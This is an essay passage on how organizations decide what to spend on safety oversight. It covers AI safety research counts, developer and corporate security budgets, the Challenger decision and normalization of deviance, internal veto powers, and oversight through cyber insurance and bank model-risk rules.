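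### Safety's share of research papers

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by title and abstract. Silva defined safety as research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable AI to prevent misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. By that definition, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook papers on AI ethics. The share across all six years depends heavily on what counts as safety.

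| What counts as safety | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk only | 28 | 0.04% |
| Silva's definition | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Silva's definition plus AI ethics | 6,408 | 9.2% |

The largest count is 229 times the smallest. The smallest probably understates the work on catastrophe, because 761 papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and some of the researchers behind them hope to use it to catch a model that deceives people. Silva's sample also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports.

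Errors by the language models matter much less than the definition. When Silva had a second model repeat the first sorting step, the two models agreed about 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to count.

Silva chose the narrow definition because AI companies use it in their own safety policies, but objects to what it excludes. 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and none of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities. Someone who considers a biased hiring tool a safety problem would use the table's last row, which makes the field three times as large as Silva's definition does.

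Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a broader definition that includes reliability, and looked only at research on generative AI. Between January 2020 and March 2025 they counted 383 safety and reliability papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 795 from six American universities. That is about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. (The shares would be 18% and 13% if the paper's totals for all generative AI research already included the safety papers, but the numbers only add up if they don't.)

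The 15% figure doesn't measure the companies' safety spending, because one paper can take a student a summer and another can use millions of dollars' worth of computing power. Strauss and colleagues also note that companies increasingly keep their findings to themselves, and that only 4% of the companies' papers deal with risks such as persuasion, misinformation and errors in medical or financial settings.

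Researchers may have moved into AI safety as much because of new AI systems or available grants as because of worry. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, participants broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, and Silva's safety share then rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024. That timing is consistent with worry playing a part. But earlier rounds of the survey showed that researchers had just become less likely to expect an extremely bad outcome, and the spread of chatbots had given them powerful new systems to study.

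### Staff and computing power at the developers

On 26 October, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed the registration statement that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand, and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power.

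Those figures cover the whole business, but they show how much depends on one company's decisions, because each percentage point of that computing power is worth about $8 billion over the life of the contracts. Mowshowitz, who often writes about the danger of extinction from AI, thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. But companies write these documents for investors, and one that spent heavily on safety might still prefer to sound ordinary. Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow development unless the whole industry does, which is how the competing companies in Gan's model behave.

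Companies' promises about safety spending are a poor substitute for records of what they spent. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people. It closed the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much.

Counts of people are a little better. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research. In 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Most of them probably work on something other than safety, since the 1,100 also include people at universities, charities and government institutes. Concern seems to be much more common than safety jobs inside the companies.

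Independent safety indexes grade what companies do, not what they spend. For the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. The institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, also concluded that the industry was failing to deal with existential threats (Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026)). These grades can't be converted into dollars, because two companies could publish equally good safety policies and assign very different numbers of people to them.

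### Charities and governments

In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In 2025 the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. The same year, Open Philanthropy, which also funded some of the surveys described earlier, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. These sums cover different periods, so they can't be added to give an annual total.

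A rough figure for safety spending is enough to compare it with total AI investment. If charities and governments together spent $1 billion a year on AI safety, several times these three commitments combined, that would be about 0.13% of the $800 billion that the Clark Center Forum expected the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026. It would also be less than a three-hundredth of the 1% of American GDP that Charles Jones suggested.

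The share spent on safety also depends on the denominator. Most of the $800 billion pays for buildings, chips and power, while safety research money goes mostly to salaries and experiments. If spending on AI research of all kinds came to $100 billion, the same $1 billion would be 1% of it. Critics who want to show neglect tend to use the larger denominator, which is fair for measuring safety against everything society puts into building AI, but misleading for comparing two kinds of research.

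### What ordinary companies budget

Most organizations that use AI don't build it, and their spending on AI safety is mixed into budgets for security, compliance and information technology. The available figures therefore come mainly from surveys by firms with something to sell. IANS, which sells research and advice to security chiefs, runs a yearly budget survey with Artico Search, an executive recruiter. Both firms benefit when companies take security seriously. IANS's *Security Budgets Under Pressure* (2025) invites security chiefs to take a survey in return for data, so participants are probably volunteers rather than a random sample.

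The table's 2024 and 2025 results come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years*, and its 2026 results come from Hinton (2026), *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*. The first two figures for cuts were calculated by subtracting the other answers from the total.

| Year | Average growth in security budgets | Budget rose | Budget stayed flat | Budget fell |
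|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8% | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| 2025 | 4% | 47% | 39% | 14% |
| 2026 | 5% | 45% | 45% | 10% |

The median company's budget didn't grow in 2026. The average rose because a minority of companies got large increases, averaging at least 11%, and because companies backed by venture capital grew their budgets by 14%. Budgets at government bodies and nonprofits grew by 1%.

AI was still the top priority for new money. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*, called it the main priority of 69% of security chiefs, but Hinton explains that they could choose several. AI as a separate item took only 3% of the average security budget. The reporter David Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, puts typical security budgets at about $1 million a year for companies with up to $100 million in revenue and more than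 $30 million for those with over $10 billion. At 3%, AI spending would be about $30,000 a year for the smaller companies and more than $900,000 for the largest.

That 3% is an unreliable measure of safety investment. It misses some spending because only 24% of the companies track AI separately, while the rest include it in the general security budget or pay for it from other departments' funds. It also overstates safety investment because much of the money buys AI as a tool, for instance to automate a security team's work. Using AI to catch hackers reduces harm from AI only if the hackers use AI too.

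Estimates of security's share of information technology spending vary by survey. IANS's 2025 survey put it at 10.9%, down from 11.9% a year earlier (Security Boulevard's *Survey Sees Drop in Cybersecurity Spending Growth Rates*). A benchmark by RH-ISAC, a group through which retailers and hotels share threat information, put it at 5.8% (Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*). The same benchmark put security at 0.75% of revenue and technology at 3.9%, which would make security 19% of technology spending. Averages over companies of very different sizes can disagree like this, so a company that compares itself with "the industry average" should first check which average it is using.

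### Do worried companies spend more?

The consulting firm PwC, which sells advice on security and AI, surveyed 3,934 executives from 71 countries in mid-2026. *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders’ AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the security and technology executives put attacks on AI systems among the five threats they were least prepared for, more than chose any other threat. *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that 52% called such attacks the biggest gap. Markovic's version is safer to repeat, because a top-five question would easily produce the 52% figure.

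Feeling unprepared is also different from thinking an attack likely. A hospital could be badly prepared for a flood that it doesn't expect.

In the same survey, 84% of security and finance leaders expected their security budgets to grow, and 58% of respondents ranked AI among their top five budget priorities. These percentages describe the whole sample, so they do not show whether worried respondents were more likely to expect an increase. For example, if the same people had answered the questions about worry and budgets, with half of them worried and 84% expecting an increase, then anywhere from 68% to 100% of the worried could have expected one. The same range would apply to the others.

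More companies also expect budget increases than get them. PwC's figure for the year before was 78%, but only 45% of the companies in the IANS survey had an increase in 2026. The samples differ, partly because PwC's includes finance leaders, but the gap is large. The consultancy BCG similarly reports that over 80% of about 300 security leaders are raising budgets into 2027. Firms that sell advice publish many optimistic forecasts like this. In the IANS survey, 64% expected growth in 2027.

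Security chiefs have complained for some time that executives' worry about cyberattacks doesn't lead to bigger security budgets. In 2025 Steve Martano of Artico said that most companies called cyberattacks one of their five greatest business risks, while most security chiefs weren't getting increases to match their growing duties (BetaNews' *Cybersecurity budget growth hits a five-year low*). Martano's firm recruits security staff, but the survey's figures on flat budgets support the complaint. Health care had one of the smallest increases that year, even though ECRI had repeatedly put cybersecurity on its list of health hazards. Companies short of cash also cut security along with everything else, even when the threats are serious. Of the security chiefs whose budgets shrank in 2026, 78% blamed company-wide cost-cutting.

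Concern may have more influence on where the money goes than on the total. When the total is flat, companies can spend more on a new concern only by spending less on an old one. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reports that large companies have raised planned spending on systems that monitor how employees use AI. This fits the September survey described earlier, in which security staff worried most about careless colleagues. In IANS's data, software rose from 29% to 35% of the average security budget while pay fell from 39% to 37%, although half of the rise in software matches the new category for AI.

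PwC's results are another sign that worry doesn't automatically lead to precautions. Only 39% of leaders had complete, formal plans for keeping the business running after an attack, and nearly a quarter weren't working on formal plans. Writing such a plan costs far less than a new software system, so lack of money is unlikely to be the only reason so many leaders don't have one.

### Why surveys of managers are weak evidence

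Even if a survey showed that worried companies were more likely to raise their budgets, company size alone could explain the result. Imagine 50 large companies, of which 80% are worried and 80% are raising their budgets, and 50 small ones, of which 20% are worried and 20% are raising theirs. Within each group, worry makes no difference to the budget. Across all 100 companies, 34 of the 50 worried ones would still be raising their budgets (68%), compared with 16 of the 50 others (32%). Regulation could produce the same misleading pattern, since banks face both stricter rules and more attacks than most shops do.

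Spending can also raise concern. A company that buys an expensive AI security system may hire people who then notice more dangers. Managers also have reasons to make their reported concern match their budget. A security chief who has just received more money will want to believe the threat justified it, and one who hopes for more has a motive to describe the threat as serious. Since the same person usually reports both concern and budget, a habit of giving high answers to every question, like the one Sjöberg found among churchgoers, would also link the two.

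In an IANS survey, about 70% of companies that tracked AI spending separately reported more AI funding, compared with 42% of those that included it in the general security budget and 31% of those where other departments paid. IANS recommends giving AI its own budget line, but a company may create one because it has already decided to spend more. Hinton points out that the survey can't show which came first.

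### What happens after a breach

A breach is the clearest example of an event that should suddenly raise concern. Among security chiefs in the IANS survey whose budgets grew in 2026, 48% gave increased business or operational risk as a reason, but only 3% mentioned a major breach elsewhere in their industry. That 3% is around seven people, since the survey covered about 500 and only some had growing budgets. This suggests that companies seldom spend more because a competitor was breached, just as lawyers learned little from other lawyers' sanctions. It doesn't show how a company reacts to its own breach.

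To measure how much a breach raises security spending, and for how long, researchers need to follow the same companies for several years. If spending at breached companies rose from $10 million to $13 million, while spending at similar companies without a breach rose from $10 million to $11 million, the breach would have added about $2 million. Repeating the comparison each year would show how long the increase lasted. Yearly surveys such as IANS's can't show this unless researchers can match each company's answers from one year to the next, because the average may change only because different companies replied.

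The comparison can also mislead. Companies with good security teams discover more of their breaches, so a recorded breach may be a sign that spending was already high. Much of the money spent after a breach goes to lawyers, letters to customers and repairs, and an accountant could record all of it as security spending.

Health care has been useful for this research because American hospitals must disclose large breaches. In a 2014 study of health care organizations, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found that security investments made before any failure were linked to fewer later breaches than those made in response to one. Outside pressure weakened the benefit of the early investments. The study is more about the effects of spending than its causes, but it implies that money spent in reaction to a breach may buy less safety than the same money spent earlier.

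Sung Choi and Eric Johnson found that hospitals that had a data breach spent more on advertising over the next two years than comparable hospitals did. The breached hospitals may have been trying to win back patients. Anyone who looked only at a hospital's total spending after a breach could mistake the extra advertising for investment in safety.

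## Whose estimate of risk sets the budget inside an organization?

Gordon and Loeb's model requires a single probability, but people in the same organization often disagree about it. If the security chief puts the chance of a breach at 20% and the chief executive puts it at 5%, the model offers no way to choose between them. NASA faced a far larger disagreement of this kind in the 1980s, and investigators recorded in unusual detail how it ended.

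### Estimates a thousand times apart

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

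The difference matters for spending. Suppose that losing a shuttle costs $3 billion, and that $1 million of repairs would remove a tenth of the danger on the next flight. The repairs would save $3 million on average by the engineers' estimate, but $3,000 by the managers'.

The shuttle's record was too short to show whether the managers or the engineers were right. NASA had flown 24 missions without losing one, which was almost certain under the managers' estimate but also 79% likely under the engineers'. Older rockets gave better evidence. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer responsible for protecting the public during launches, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that for a vehicle with people on board, the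 probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

But engineers didn't all agree with one another. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a failure on a given flight.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
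|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The Rocketdyne engineers' estimate was about a thirtieth of the Marshall engineers', and the outsider's was the highest. Affiliation bias would produce this pattern, but four estimates are far too few to establish it. Feynman made his own rough calculation from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half. If at least one more unknown fault turned up in the next 250,000 seconds, or 500 flights for one engine, the risk would be at least 1 in 500 per engine per flight.

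### The night before the launch

Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On the afternoon before the launch, engineers in Utah at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. Cold rubber is stiffer and fills gaps more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared this to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

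On the evening before Challenger's launch, 34 people at three sites joined a teleconference. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reproduces their testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. On that flight, a year before, more soot had blown past the seals than on any other. But soot had also blown past on a flight at 75°F, and someone on the call said this didn't fit the engineers' theory about cold. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly, who had inspected the hardware from both flights, said the damage from the cold one was much worse. He was asked to quantify the danger but had no numbers to give.

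George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation "appalled" him but that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

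Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that night it ended up trying to prove the boosters would fail. Reversing the burden of proof can decide a case like this by itself. If the evidence suggests a 10% chance of disaster, nobody can prove that the launch is safe or that it is unsafe, so whichever side has to prove its case will lose.

NASA's standard of evidence also changed depending on the conclusion. NASA had defended its reliability figures by saying that crewed spaceflight relied more on engineering judgment than on numerical probabilities. But when the engineers offered their judgment on the teleconference, NASA asked them for numbers. Toxicologists in industry similarly trusted animal tests less after a test had found cancer.

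The officials who made the final launch decision were not told about the argument beforehand. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and a colleague phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, to say that rough seas might stop ships from recovering the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings, because Mulloy considered that question settled at a lower level. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

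The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers, at Marshall's urging, had overruled their engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer". That account explains the teleconference fairly well, but it doesn't explain why experts at both organizations had spent years flying with seals they knew were failing.

### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster as a likely case of misconduct, but her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, reached a different conclusion. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the records showed that NASA had a clear process for making decisions and consistently followed it. Vaughan called the failure the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept as normal something their own rules once prohibited.

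Vaughan explained the process in a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The design didn't allow hot gas to erode the O-rings at all. When erosion first appeared, on the second shuttle flight, engineers studied it, calculated that the seals could survive more damage than they had suffered, and accepted it. That decision became a precedent for the next one. Engineers could easily explain away later warnings. Some flights came back with little or no damage, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some damage came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually erosion became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

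Feynman criticized the reasoning in one of these calculations. Gas had eroded an O-ring a third of its radius deep, and in a test a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed and has no safety factor of three, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack. He added that surviving earlier flights was no more reassuring than surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

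The main engines had a similar history. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had yet failed.

Vaughan's account changes the story of managers ignoring engineers in two ways. First, the engineers had helped normalize the damage. Boisjoly told the commission that test results had made him comfortable about continuing to fly under normal conditions, and he objected when the forecast fell outside them. Second, following the rules made people more confident. NASA had a four-level review before each flight, but senior officials depended on the project teams for information, so the reviews passed on the teams' belief that the erosion was acceptable. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the organization's structure hid the danger without anyone having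 to lie. Tight budgets and launch schedules also left little time to study a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

This account shouldn't excuse everyone. Mulloy had formally restricted launches because of O-ring damage, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row, and the officials above him didn't know it existed. Nobody plotted the trend either, though the head of quality at Marshall said afterwards that the data "just jumps off the page". The joints that failed on Challenger had shown one problem in the first nine flights, then erosion or leaking gas on more than half of the next sixteen.

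The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is the best evidence for Vaughan's view. Insulating foam had struck shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA treated the damage as routine maintenance. When foam hit Columbia's wing at launch, engineers asked for satellite pictures, but managers blocked the request because it hadn't gone through the proper channels. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. If bad managers had been the whole cause of the Challenger accident, new managers should have prevented a similar one. The investigating board's report also blamed NASA's organization, but this is only partly independent support, because Vaughan worked for the board and wrote most of the relevant chapter.

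### Operators, engineers and executives

Lund's two hats suggest that engineers and managers learn to look for different things. In *Three Cultures of Management* (1996), Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist at MIT, argued that organizations often fail to learn because three occupational cultures inside them don't understand one another. His "operators" do the organization's daily work, as pilots, nurses and control-room staff do. His "engineers" design technology of any kind, including software and financial systems. His "executives" are chief executives and the people who report to them.

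| Culture | What its members rely on | What they treat as a threat | What they wanted at nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Teamwork, trust and improvisation | Surprises, and rules that don't fit them | Money for training and redesign, and room to bend some procedures |
| Engineers | Good design and automation | Human error | Standard solutions that need no human action |
| Executives | Budgets and control systems | Financial trouble | Lower costs |

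The last column comes from research on nuclear plants by John Carroll and Constance Perin, which Schein summarizes. The groups wanted such different things that the plants often changed nothing. Schein doesn't say any of the three groups is wrong. Executives are supposed to worry about money, and engineers are supposed to design systems that tolerate mistakes.

Schein thought that executives and engineers learn more from peers in other companies than from their own subordinates. So one manager who comes to understand the operators won't change the organization much, because a replacement will probably arrive with the old assumptions. This would help explain why the same problems returned at NASA, though Schein relied on a set of cases, which don't show how often this happens.

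The Challenger case fits Schein's scheme imperfectly, because his engineers like abstract, permanent solutions, while Boisjoly argued from photographs of black grease. Lund's change of mind supports Steve Rayner's view, discussed earlier, that outlooks on risk belong to settings rather than to people. Lund had the same training and evidence after he was asked to think as a manager, but pressure from a customer had changed too, so one evening can't settle the question.

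The scheme suggests where to look for disagreements about AI. If nurses trust a diagnostic tool too much, its designers may want to make it more accurate, the hospital's executives may ask what checking its results costs, and the nurses may want more time per patient. All three groups could agree on how often the tool is wrong and still propose different budgets.

### Chief executives and security chiefs

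At NASA, managers were less worried than technical staff. In cybersecurity, the two groups differ more over which danger comes first. The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 people in 92 countries for its 2026 report, including 105 chief executives and 316 chief information security officers, according to Computer Weekly. The Forum's *The view from the top* (2026) reports that chief executives ranked online fraud and phishing first and AI vulnerabilities second. A year earlier they had put ransomware first. Security chiefs still put ransomware first, and the Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that they remained concerned about attacks through suppliers.

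Several things could explain the difference. A ransomware attack can shut down every system that a security chief is responsible for, while fraud costs money directly and often targets senior staff. Chief executives may also respond more to new threats in the news, as Slovic's research on unfamiliar hazards would suggest. Security chiefs may be slower to notice new dangers because their routines and tools are designed for old ones.

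A ranking doesn't show how worried anyone is, though. A security chief could think AI more dangerous than the chief executive does and still rank it below ransomware. Also, only 105 chief executives were in the sample. If 30% of them had chosen a hazard, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, enough to change the order of hazards with similar percentages.

The difference could still affect budgets, since chief executives usually have more say over the total and security chiefs have more say over how to divide it. If the chief executive approves extra money because of AI, the security chief has a reason to describe a project as AI security even when it mainly protects against ransomware. FM magazine's *AI vulnerabilities emerge as fastest-growing cyber risk* reports that the share of respondents whose organizations assess the security of AI tools rose from 37%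 to 64% in a year. Some of that growth probably reflects attention from senior executives, though more organizations also had AI tools to assess.

### Who is responsible for AI inside a company?

AI governance means the rules and checks that an organization applies to the AI it builds or uses. Surveys by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, have found that the department responsible for it varies between organizations, and is most often privacy, legal and compliance, or information technology. These surveys probably overstate the role of privacy teams, because privacy professionals are the people the IAPP can most easily reach.

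The choice of department matters because each one has its own idea of what can go wrong. A privacy lawyer will ask whether the company may lawfully use the data, and an IT manager will ask whether the system is secure and reliable. Neither job usually involves judging whether an AI system would mislead its users, so a company could fund its governance program well and still spend nothing on that question.

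Some companies have instead hired specialists in responsible AI, who try to make products fairer and safer. In a 2021 study, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and found that companies mostly acted in response to outside pressure and often measured success in ways that didn't reward the work. Sanna Ali and colleagues reported in 2023 that such specialists struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches. Their concerns were hard to express in the numbers managers used to set goals, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a concern was also a personal risk, especially for staff from marginalized groups. Boisjoly had also struggled to get attention and to put his concerns into numbers in 1986.

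David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 for a 2023 study of what engineers do about their ethical concerns. Even engineers with valuable skills often lacked the power to resolve a concern, and some kept quiet because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs. The researchers suggested that engineers needed collective power more than training in spotting ethical problems.

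These studies are small, and people with frustrating experiences may have been more willing to talk. Most of the interviews also predate the spread of chatbots. More recently, company staff told Field and colleagues that automated AI research was discussed openly, whereas some of Widder's engineers had stayed silent. But employees who are free to discuss a danger may still be unable to delay a product because of it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* acted collectively, much as Widder and colleagues recommended, but signing gave them no authority over release dates or budgets.

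### When does a warning reach the budget?

Thiokol had something close to a veto over the Challenger launch, because Hardy had said he wouldn't launch over its objection. It gave up the veto within about half an hour. The veto belonged to the company, whose managers could overrule its engineers. A veto protects a professional judgment better when the professional holds it personally. At scheduled American airlines, for example, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground share legal responsibility for releasing a flight, and the flight can't leave unless both agree.

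People who can veto a flight will probably cancel too many, because they take the blame for a disaster they allowed, while hardly anyone blames them for canceling a flight that would have been safe. In the NASA (2006) volume, the political scientist Todd La Porte argues that organizations running dangerous systems must pursue production as seriously as safety, because a shuttle that never flies also fails its mission. An AI company could limit the problem by giving its safety staff the power to delay a release for a fixed period, after which the board would have to decide.

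Direct access to top management is a weaker power, and NASA's experience shows how it can fail. Before Challenger, the headquarters safety office had 20 people, according to the commission's chapter *The Silent Safety Program*. One spent a quarter of their time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. Nobody thought to invite any safety staff to the pre-launch teleconference.

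The commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created one whose head reported to NASA's top official. It also hired more safety staff after Challenger, but later cut them again. Vaughan found that the office never got direct authority over safety staff at the space centers. Their money still came from the activities they were checking, so project managers controlled much of what they could do. A responsible-AI team that depends on a product group for its budget is in the same position, wherever it sits on the organization chart.

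A legal duty can affect the budget more directly. European data protection law requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer and give the officer the resources to do the job. The organization may not tell the officer what to conclude or fire the officer for doing the job. The officer reports to the highest level of management. These rules may be one reason AI governance so often ends up with privacy teams, which already had staff, money and access to senior managers. The officer has no veto, though, and can only advise.

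California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives some safety staff part of this protection. Developers may not punish employees for reporting a serious danger if those employees assess the risk of critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, and must generally share the reports with their officers and directors at least every three months. Under such a rule, a warning like Boisjoly's would reach people who could pay for a fix, but perhaps months after a launch, and they would not have to spend anything in response.

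## What makes organizations adopt oversight when professions disagree?

California's rule still depends on persuading the directors, but an insurer, a bank examiner or a lawmaker can make a check the condition of something the company needs. Managers then comply even if they think the danger is negligible. Courts did this to lawyers when they began to punish invented citations, regardless of what the lawyers thought of chatbots.

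### Insurance

An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has its own reason to ask how they prevent accidents. A chief executive who thinks a breach very unlikely may still buy a security system because a big customer or a lender requires insurance, and no insurer will sell a policy without such a system.

This only works for risks that insurers are willing to cover, and they are wary of AI for two reasons. One is that many customers could claim at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it expects about 100 a year, and $140 million is nearly always enough to pay them. Now suppose all 10,000 customers rely on the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that a fault in the model harms all of them. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99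 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

The other reason is the lack of past claims. An insurer that can't tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk will want to charge for 3%, and a customer who believes the risk is 1% will find that too expensive and go without. So disagreement about risk can still stop a customer from buying insurance, even though insurance seemed to avoid that problem.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 losses caused at once by one AI failure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions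 for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, so a business could lose cover for its chatbot at its next renewal.

Other insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays when an AI system performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own safety standard. Both companies provide oversight by inspecting a system before they cover it. It is too early to tell from claims records whether these inspections prevent losses.

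In the late 2010s, insurers sold cyber insurance cheaply and asked buyers few questions. Then ransomware gangs, which lock a company's files and demand payment, became far more active. According to Fitch Ratings, claims on American stand-alone cyber policies rose to about 73% of premiums in 2020. The broker Marsh reported that prices in the United States more than doubled in the year to the end of 2021. Insurers also began to require controls such as a second proof of identity at login, software that monitors each computer for intruders, and backups that attackers can't reach.

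In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it required a second proof of identity for remote and administrative access, but Travelers said that only the manufacturer's firewall had this protection. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

Claims fell from 73% of premiums to about 43% by 2022, but this is weak evidence that the controls worked. A 70% rise in prices would produce that drop with no change in claims, and prices rose by more than that. Ransomware gangs also collected less money in 2022, when the war in Ukraine disrupted some of them. Better evidence comes from Marsh McLennan, which in 2023 compared customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, by removing unneeded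 features and fixing insecure settings, were less than one-fifth as likely to have an incident. Companies with good security staff would also take many other precautions, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of hardening alone.

It is much easier to show that organizations adopted oversight than to show what effect it had. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research institute, concluded that cyber insurers had done little so far to improve their customers' security. Insurers made stricter demands after they had lost money, and they knew what to demand because they had learned from thousands of claims how attackers got in. Cyber insurance prices have fallen since 2023, and insurers competing for customers have less power to insist on anything. AI insurers have not yet had such losses or built up such claims records.

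### Bank examiners

Without waiting for a claim, bank supervisors such as examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) can ask to see how a bank checks its models while the bank is still making money from them.

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much they could lose in a bad week. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many of these models assumed that house prices in different regions wouldn't all fall together, the same mistake as treating 10,000 users of one AI model as independent. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its top-rated bundles of mortgage debt a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, but about 28% of them defaulted.

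In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Banks were to keep an inventory of every model they used, were developing or had recently retired. People who had neither built a model nor relied on it were to validate it before the bank used it and regularly afterwards. The regulators called this principle "effective challenge" and said it required incentives, competence and influence; Thiokol's engineers had the competence but too little influence.

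None of this required a bank's traders and validators to agree on how risky a model was. Traders could still think the validators were too cautious, as long as the validators could hold a model back.

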